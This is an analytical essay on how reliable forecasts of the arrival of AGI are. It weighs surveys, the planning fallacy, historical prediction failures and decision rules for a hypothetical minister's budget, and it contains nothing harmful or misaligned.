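| They can break the problem into parts | Partly true: forecasters can treat computing power, spending and algorithms separately |
| Decision aids are common | A few formal models exist |

Most of the table is discouraging, but the last two rows suggest a way to improve on intuition. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgments, not to a date calculated from written assumptions, which other people can check. It is unclear how much this helps. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals typically build the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Some models also need an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and such estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A calculated date may therefore depend on several guesses instead of one.

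Forecasters can get feedback on smaller questions. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which showed that keeping score can identify people who forecast much better than others. But someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may not be good at predicting AGI.

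These findings apply to people who expect AGI to take decades as well as to those who expect it soon. A professor who feels that AGI is fifty years away has had no more feedback on that judgment than a programmer who feels it is five years away. Kahneman, Klein and Shanteau give the minister grounds to discount both judgments, and perhaps to ask both people what they expect to see within two years.

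### Probabilities without grounds

Governments also have to justify what they do, which raises the standard that a forecast must meet. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for instance, it has to explain why, and a probability alone doesn't do that. They are writing about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic, and reject each.

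A forecaster can reason by induction from similar past cases. Insurers estimate drivers' risk this way, and choosing different past data might change their estimate by something like 20%, which they can tolerate. People have proposed comparing human extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

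A forecaster can instead deduce the probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often to expect one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to calculate how much computing power AGI would need from how much the brain uses, but find the assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids.

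That leaves subjective probabilities, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from almost zero to 1%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

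A good track record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster is right about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second could overestimate the probability of a rare disaster by a factor of thousands. Yet an organiser would have to score about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster come out ahead.

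The problem with rare events mostly doesn't apply to the date of AGI. Researchers B and C say 10% and 1%, and ordinary scoring can tell such people apart. Suppose they gave those answers to a long series of similar but independent questions. On average, about 20 results would favour B by 20 to 1 if the events happened 10% of the time, and about 40 would favour C by as much if they happened 1% of the time. But questions similar enough to the arrival of AGI are hard to find, which also limits short-term tournaments.

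Groups also disagree much less about dates than about extinction, where estimates differ a hundredfold. The median years that LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave for AGI were only three years apart, though that doesn't make either group right. The objections to induction and deduction carry over to dates better, because past technologies differ from AGI in many ways and nobody has a theory of how much computing AGI needs.

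Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think that success with some is evidence of skill at others. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which more than 1,300 forecasters had given a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought such exams revealed little about whether AI could replace workers. They would rather see forecasts of effects on jobs or military spending. Their position is narrower than researcher A's, since they accept probabilities for any clearly defined outcome that isn't too unlike what forecasters have faced before.

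### Acting without a number

The usual reply to researcher A is that the minister's decision implies a probability anyway, and turning down the 3 billion programme implies one below 3%. Suppose that in the same week the minister approves another programme, costing 5 billion, that would prevent a separate 100 billion of harm if AGI arrived by the end of 2030. Approving it makes sense only if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. No probability fits both decisions, and a minister who had written down even a rough estimate would have noticed the conflict.

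In a related objection, a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. They had put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, and recommended policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible. The reader thought that policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof is a reasonable rule for bans, which restrict freedom. It helps less with the minister's budget, because the money has other uses and refusing to spend it could also hurt people.

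The reply assumes that the minister weighs each outcome by its probability, but some decision rules use no probabilities. One of them, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. If the minister prepares and AGI doesn't arrive, the regret is the 3 billion wasted, whereas if the minister fails to prepare and AGI does arrive, it is a net loss of 97 billion. The rule therefore favours preparing, without any estimate of how likely AGI is.

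But under the same rule, the minister would also approve a programme costing 49 billion, even if the chance of AGI were one in a million, because the regret from not preparing would still be larger, at 51 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar warning when they compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. So researcher A can consistently refuse to give a probability, but the minister then needs another way to keep tiny chances from justifying enormous costs. In practice, that probably means judging at least whether the chance is negligible.

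### Uncertainty among those closest to the technology

Some sociologists see reluctance to predict as a sign of expertise. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and deliberately didn't ask for dates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and argue that asking for dates hides how uncertain and varied scientific opinion is. They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that the survey came before reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so opinion may have changed since.

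O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. They link this to the idea that "distance lends enchantment", which Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch use in *The Golem at Large* to explain why scientific disputes look simpler from far away. They also cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who made the idea more precise in his work on nuclear missiles.

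*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the work. It is high among the people who produce the knowledge, lower among those who are committed to the technology but rely on others' knowledge of it, and high again among outsiders who distrust it or back a rival. The trough is the dip in the middle of the graph. Judgments about the accuracy of US missiles followed this pattern. The United States never fired the missiles along the Arctic routes they would take in a war, so these judgments rested on tests elsewhere and on theory. The engineers who made them knew how much could be wrong with them. Officials who supported the missile programme but took the figures from others were more confident. Opponents also had doubts, including Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, who preferred bombers.

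The UCL survey doesn't show that cautious AI researchers belong at the uncertain end of this curve, or that confident executives belong in the trough. O'Donovan and colleagues report no test of whether respondents who worked more closely on AI were less sure of their views. They show that researchers' opinions vary, but people can disagree widely while each feels certain. They compare "don't know" answers on only a few questions. On one of these, about which texts and images companies may use for training, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public. This is weak evidence, because the question is about policy rather than technology, but it suggests that researchers are more sure of their views than the public.

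It is also hard to say who is closest to AI. An academic may understand the theory of neural networks in detail but have no access to the newest systems. Staff at the leading companies see those systems first, and Sarma and colleagues note that some of these companies' leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Those leaders might be insiders with better evidence, or committed supporters who rely on their engineers' results. We can't tell which from MacKenzie's curve. Even a researcher who clearly belongs at the uncertain end of the curve has a reason to give a wide range of dates, rather than a late date.

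### Planning without a date

Smith and Stern (2011) draw much the same distinction as Knight in discussing decisions about climate change. They call uncertainty imprecision when it can be given usable probabilities and ambiguity when it can't. AGI probably involves both. A forecaster can give rough probabilities for how much computing power companies will buy next year, but may have little basis for assigning probabilities to the number of discoveries still missing. Planners who can't resolve the ambiguity can still ask which preparations would be worth having in several different scenarios.

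Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach. (Language models drafted most of their RAND study, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They would use AGI forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. A government prepares for a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11 even if it thinks one unlikely, and doesn't wait for experts to agree on the odds. It needs only to judge that the event is plausible and would matter, and that current plans don't cover it.

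Sarma and colleagues take seriously the harm that could follow if AGI arrives earlier or later than expected. If it arrives early and governments are unprepared, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards. If it arrives late, early work on testing AI and training officials would still have been useful, but badly designed rules could have protected large companies from competition and discouraged research. Planners may give too little weight to the inventions that people never pursued, because nobody can count them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the fear of being unprepared can justify almost any precaution, as minimax regret justified the 49 billion.

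The minister doesn't have to commit all 3 billion at once. Suppose that spending 0.3 billion now on plans and staff would let the minister finish the job quickly after a clear warning, for another 2.7 billion. Suppose also that the warning would come in time in half of the cases where AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and never in the others. The expected net benefits, in billions, are then as follows.

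| | If B is right (10%) | If C is right (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 3 billion now | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Spend 0.3 billion now and wait for a warning | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Spending everything now is the best option if B is right and the worst if C is. The smaller programme beats doing nothing in both cases, so the minister can justify it without deciding between them. False alarms would reduce its value, and if C is right, the programme stops being worthwhile once the chance of spending the 2.7 billion on a false alarm reaches about 7%. The result also depends on invented numbers, and a probability well below C's would make even the smaller programme a bad investment. Still, the minister only needs to judge whether the probability is above roughly 0.6%, which is easier than choosing a date.

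A plan of this kind needs agreed signs that it is time to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and governments did not change policy much after any one of these. People tend to argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response may depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

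Different kinds of preparation also call for acting on different signs. Sarma and colleagues think governments can adjust support for workers who lose their jobs as the effects on employment appear, provided the programmes and funding are already in place. For security, they favour acting when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory, before the product is on sale, and planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. They admit that if AGI comes as soon as some company leaders expect, many of their recommended preparations would not be ready.

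Waiting for a sign therefore still requires a judgment about time. If the minister's programme takes two years, a warning one year before AGI is too late. Researcher A can decline to name the year AGI will arrive, but the minister still has to estimate how much warning there is likely to be, and start any work that would take longer than that without waiting for the sign.

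## The case that past experience supports late dates

People who defend late dates give the minister a forecast to plan with, which researcher A does not. They reach it by taking the outside view, a way of reasoning that comes from research on ordinary projects. For about sixty years, AI researchers who expected human-level machines within a couple of decades have been wrong, so we should expect new forecasts of that kind to be too early as well.

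### Why plans run late

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has taken longer. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it among students finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took more than 55.

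In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that managers make the same mistake with their companies' money. They take the inside view of each project, relying on its plan, which leaves out most of the ways the project can go wrong. Each mishap may be unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. It has three steps:

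1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Find out how the results in that class varied, for instance how far each project went over budget.
3. Place the new project within that range, and raise its estimate by enough to give the level of safety the client wants.

In 2004, consultants used this procedure to check the basic estimate of £255 million for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. They needed to know only how far comparable rail projects had gone over their estimates, not what would go wrong with the tram. Half had gone more than 40% over, and a fifth more than 57% over. Adding 40% gave £357 million, a budget with an even chance of being enough. Adding 57% gave £400 million, which should be enough four times out of five.

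*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites evidence that taking the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases, makes forecasts more accurate, at least in some domains. This is hard to do for AGI because nobody has ever finished an AGI project. The nearest substitute is the record of past forecasts about AI, which a forecaster can use to check how late the predicted advances came.

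### The forecasts that failed

Some of the most confident early forecasts came from the founders of the field. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him, so the 1967 forecast is more reliable evidence.

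Funders lost patience with AI research. In 1966 a committee told the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding for it ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a harsh review of AI to Britain's Science Research Council, which then cut its support for the field. Companies spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, mainly on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), until that market collapsed. Researchers call the periods of reduced funding "AI winters".

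A researcher who lived through an AI winter had good reason to avoid naming an early date. An early date that fails can damage the whole field's reputation, while a date in the next century carries almost no risk for the person who gives it. This may well explain some of the caution among senior researchers, but it isn't evidence that late dates are right.

The size of the errors is better evidence. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, so chess took 39 years instead of ten. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years, and 61 years later they still can't. A forecaster could lengthen new estimates in proportion to these overruns, as Flyvbjerg does with rail budgets. The 2024 AI Impacts survey put HLMI 18 years away. Simon's forecast has already run to three times its length, and tripling the survey's estimate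 to 54 years gives 2078, which is later than even researcher C's median of 2060.

The calculation is fragile because it rests on one finished case and one still running, whereas Edinburgh's consultants had dozens of finished rail projects. Simon made both forecasts, and people remember them because they failed. The calculation also doesn't justify C's 1% for the next four years. The seventy years since the field began contain only about seventeen periods of that length, and seventeen failures are too few to show that the chance in the next one is 1% rather than 5%.

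Armstrong and colleagues find one early case in which a sceptic predicted better than the insiders. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, the organisers expected a carefully selected group to make a significant advance in one summer. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI would run into serious difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth forecast should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable, because the leading experts made it. But that forecast was wildly wrong, and Dreyfus correctly foresaw the difficulties. The case shows that expertise in building AI didn't prevent the planning fallacy, though one case can't show that outsiders generally predict better.

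### Ninety-five predictions

A larger collection of predictions helps with the worry that people remember only the spectacular failures. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned a 50% chance. He didn't adjust dates for somewhat weaker or stronger AI, because the two kinds were about equally common.

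The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was about twenty years ahead, and 34 of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in much the same way.

A common explanation for forecasts of twenty years is that the date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody will prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

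Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates, came from a spreadsheet error. If correct, it would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about the question. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 of its entries read "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper. That label apparently covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made the mistake, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in their 2026 study for RAND.

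Armstrong then recalculated the results, using groups that AI Impacts had drawn up.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but the groups do seem to differ. The people who always seem to say "twenty years" are mainly futurists and researchers trying to build AGI. Other AI researchers were only half as likely as AGI researchers to predict around twenty years, and nearly a quarter of their dates were more than 75 years away. Caution was therefore common among mainstream AI researchers well before the current argument about it. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, which would explain much of the difference but wouldn't show which group judged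 better.

The collection also can't show that late dates are more accurate. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, but no one could yet tell whether a prediction of 2100 was right. Armstrong and Sotala conclude only that everyone should be much less certain about any date, which supports a wide range like Ord's more than a late median.

The expected date for human-level AI has moved earlier from one AI Impacts survey to the next. If researchers were repeating a comfortable number, the date would have moved later each time. A sceptic might point out that the 18 years in the latest survey fall in the usual window, but the old habit of saying twenty years doesn't explain why the date moved earlier.

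Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason why the outside view suits trams better than AI. They distinguish insight from "grind", which needs only hard work and money. People outside a project can often estimate how long grind will take, and building a tram line is mostly grind. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. A proof arrived in November 2026, with the help of AI. A century and a half of failure was reasonable evidence about mathematicians working as they always had, but not about what they could do with a tool that didn't exist yet.

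### Measuring the distance already covered

The economist Robin Hanson asks people who have spent twenty years in one subfield of AI how far it has moved towards human-level ability in that time. He then makes the forecast himself, by assuming that progress will continue at the same pace. This answers part of Kahneman and Klein's objection to expert forecasts, because researchers have watched their own subfield for decades.

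In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, Hanson guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He then informally asked other researchers he met about their own subfields, and they generally put progress at under 10%, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in twenty years, the remaining 95% will take another 380 years at that pace. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson concluded that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that AI with broad abilities would probably take longer because it requires most subfields to reach that level.

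The main objection is that progress may speed up. A modest acceleration, repeated for decades, would remove most of the centuries from the estimate. The table below shows how long the remaining progress would take if the pace has been steady and stays that way, or if it has been doubling at regular intervals and continues to do so.

| Progress in the past 20 years | Steady pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Pace doubles every 10 years |
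|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years | 68 years | 39 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 49 years | 30 years |

The result depends far more on the acceleration than on whether the expert says 5% or 10%, and experts disagree about the acceleration. An early summary of Hanson's survey mentions only one person who had noticed any. A later summary, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, reports that 44% of those who answered that question had noticed acceleration, as had 67% of respondents in AI Impacts' own 2016 survey.

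AI Impacts also applied Hanson's method to the 2016 survey, still assuming a steady pace. The answers from all respondents implied 36 years, while those from people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142. Hanson could fairly say that his method calls for the second group, because the others had not seen twenty years of progress. However, people who stay in one subfield that long may be working on unusually slow problems, and answers about machine learning as a whole implied only 32 years.

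The meaning of "5% of the way" is also unclear. There is no agreed unit of distance to human-level ability, so each answer includes a guess about how much remains, which the method was meant to avoid. Hanson also collected his answers before large language models existed. Those models have improved translation, programming and question answering together, so the subfields no longer advance separately.

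Hanson has another argument that doesn't depend on the percentages. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the current AI boom looks much like earlier ones from the outside. If progress comes in many small steps, and nobody knows how many are left, he sees no reason to think the field is five years from the end rather than halfway. This is a sensible starting point for someone with no other information, but it gives the minister less guidance if there are good measures of how close human-level AI is, or if a single discovery could bring it much closer.

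### Rodney Brooks keeps score

Brooks, who gave the latest date in Ford's book, 2200, has also made public predictions that can be checked. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most of them give a year before which he thinks something will not happen. They include the following, as listed in his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

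| Prediction | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2035 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | Not before 2050 |

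Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He had expected a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as a success for this prediction, though he admits he had no idea what form the advance would take. This scoring is generous, because he describes language models as built from the same kind of network with many more layers.

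The format of Brooks's predictions also favours him. He predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come "no earlier than" 2028. Such a forecast can only fail if the robots come sooner, so even a date that is far too early or far too late can look correct for years. In mid-2026 he declared the prediction correct, but added that the real date was much further away. Brooks's results are good evidence that many technology companies promised too much in 2018, but they don't show that his own later dates are accurate.

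Brooks also grades his own predictions, though he does so openly and sometimes against his own interest. For one prediction about driverless taxis, he now counts services in which remote staff help the cars, which makes it easier for events to prove him wrong. But when Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's old predictions, they found the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. Brooks's record would be more useful if outside judges assessed it.

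Most of Brooks's unresolved predictions are about robots that have to cope with stairs, clutter and people. AGI, as most forecasters define it, only has to do intellectual work. So even if Brooks is right that nobody will have a convincing robot dog before 2048, AGI could still arrive by 2030.

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) argues more generally that people go wrong by confusing processes that move at different speeds. A new research idea needs ten to twenty years, sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration, but excitement about it can spread within months. Even software then typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. Brooks traces language models back to a mathematical model of the neuron from 1943. When a reader suggested that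 the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake in all of his examples.

Brooks is right that people often think their own time is special. But he could say the same in a period that really was different, so his point can't settle whether this is one. ChatGPT spread far faster than his usual pace for software, although trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. His first time scale also includes a "gold rush" after an idea has proved itself, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. His scheme therefore allows AGI to come soon if it needs only such improvements to language models, but if it needs a new idea that nobody has begun to develop, he would expect it to take at least ten to twenty years.

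### Fast progress, slow effects

Someone can also expect AI to improve quickly but the world to change slowly. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks that people who said AI would get much better very fast have clearly been right. To him, that makes it more puzzling that there has so far been no growth boom or mass unemployment.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because its effects depend on several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. The last stage may require new business models or laws, just as factories had to reorganise before they benefited much from electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies,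 so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

Early figures on use fit this picture. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures cover the use of chatbots a few years ago, before agents could take over long tasks, so they measure only the early spread of AI.

In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. New test scores can't refute their forecast, but a rapid change in employment or productivity could.

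Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, separate AI's capabilities from its effects even more plainly. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how the trials could be faster, which implies that governments can change some of these limits. Citing them as evidence that powerful AI is decades away misreads them.

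They are more doubtful about one route to rapid progress, in which AI takes over AI research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them on the basis of poor data. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts, so the result is at most a warning against judging agents only by tasks that a computer can mark.

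The same essay gives a more general reason why research might speed up less than people expect. The slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster and left the remaining tenth unchanged, the whole would go only about nine times faster. That would still be an extraordinary change, and the two sides disagree about how much of the work resists automation.

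The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that progress faces strict speed limits. The comparison with electricity is weaker for an AI that can do most intellectual work, because such an AI could help redesign a factory, retrain its managers or start a rival firm, which electric motors could not do. Some delays would probably remain, since the AI could not make a trial patient's illness progress faster or force a parliament to change the law.

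The minister needs to know whether an expert's late date is for AGI's arrival or for its spread through the economy. Suppose B is right that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but that if it arrives, it has only a one-in-five chance of spreading through the economy by then. If the 100 billion of harm would come from mass unemployment, the chance of that harm is 2%, and the 3 billion programme is no longer worth its cost. If the harm could come from a single system in a laboratory, or from someone who stole a copy, slow adoption would not prevent it, and the chance would still be 10%.

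## The case that researchers are relying on the wrong comparisons

The minister could accept the whole record of failed AI forecasts and still doubt that it applies to the next four years. Critics of late dates think it mostly doesn't. They accuse cautious researchers of three errors, and a researcher can make any one of them without the others:

- comparing today's AI with old predictions that failed, although computers, budgets and methods have changed since then;
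- judging how far the field has to go by how hard their own problems feel with today's tools;
- concluding from "I don't know how to build it" that it must be a long way off.

### Old failures and new conditions

When Simon and Minsky made their forecasts in the 1960s, the fastest computers carried out a few million operations a second. A single AI chip now carries out about a thousand trillion, and companies train models on tens of thousands of chips at once. In 1963 the US defence department gave MIT about $2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's group. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Today's systems also learn from data, whereas the early programs followed rules that people wrote.

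The failure of AI's founders is poor evidence about the next few years if they failed mainly because their computers were too weak, but it may count as much as ever if they failed because nobody understood intelligence. Nobody can prove which explanation is right, but the minister can decide without proof. Suppose that researcher C's 1% is right if the old failures are a fair comparison, and that researcher B's 10% is right if they aren't. If *p* is the chance that they aren't, the overall probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 1% + 9% × *p*. This passes the minister's 3% threshold once *p* is above 22%, so to turn down the programme, the minister would have to be at least 78% sure that the old failures are a fair comparison.

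However, changed conditions don't make an early date likely. By the mid-1980s the fastest computers were hundreds of times faster than those of 1965 and companies were spending heavily on AI, but progress still stalled.

### How hard this year's work feels

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known attack on confident predictions that AGI is far off. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noticed that heads of AI laboratories usually gave three reasons for thinking AGI was decades away. They didn't know how to build it with present technology, they knew how much work it took to get present systems to do anything impressive, and they saw every day how stupid those systems were.

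Yudkowsky thinks the amount of work is almost irrelevant to when human-level AI will arrive. He asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But leading researchers don't work on the problems that have become easy, because their employers pay them to work on whatever is barely possible, so their work would feel just as hard if the field were moving quickly.

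This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that something is difficult, but it doesn't show that AGI is close. The five-year estimate is about how soon hard things become easy, whereas AGI requires things that nobody had yet done.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Programs then scored 50–60%, and guessing would score 50%. The panellist was confident that no program would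 reach 80–90% within two years.

Yudkowsky concluded that researchers who said AGI was decades away had no real model of progress, reasoning that anyone able to rule out AGI for ten years should have a list of lesser feats to rule out for two. But people may also stay silent because they need time to think of a good example or dislike being wrong in front of colleagues. The panellist's forecast also held. A program reached about 70% within months, but *WinoGrande*, a paper by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, did not report 90% until July 2019, less than a year after the deadline. So at least one expert could make a sound two-year forecast when asked, though AI had largely mastered the task by the third year.

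### Not seeing a way

According to Yudkowsky, experts who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. His first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew.

Wilbur's pessimism in 1901 is well attested, but the figure of fifty years isn't. The figure comes from a speech that Great Aviation Quotes, a collection of quotations, dates to 5 November 1908 in Paris. A chronology from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission confirms that the Aéro-Club de France held a banquet for Wilbur that day. But *Not within a Thousand Years*, an account of the brothers' 1901 glider tests, quotes Wilbur recalling that he had said people would not fly "within our lifetime". Orville remembered "a thousand years". The brothers gave all these versions after they had flown, when a failed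 prediction made a good story.

The Wright brothers were discouraged because their 1901 glider produced much less lift than their formula predicted, and they suspected that some of the published figures they had used were wrong. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they were close to giving up until the engineer Octave Chanute invited them to address a society of engineers. They then measured lift themselves in a small wind tunnel, and their 1902 glider flew well. They had solved in about a year a problem that had seemed unlikely to be solved in their lifetimes.

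Yudkowsky's other main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi. In early 1939, weeks after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard feared a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When pressed, he put the chance at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

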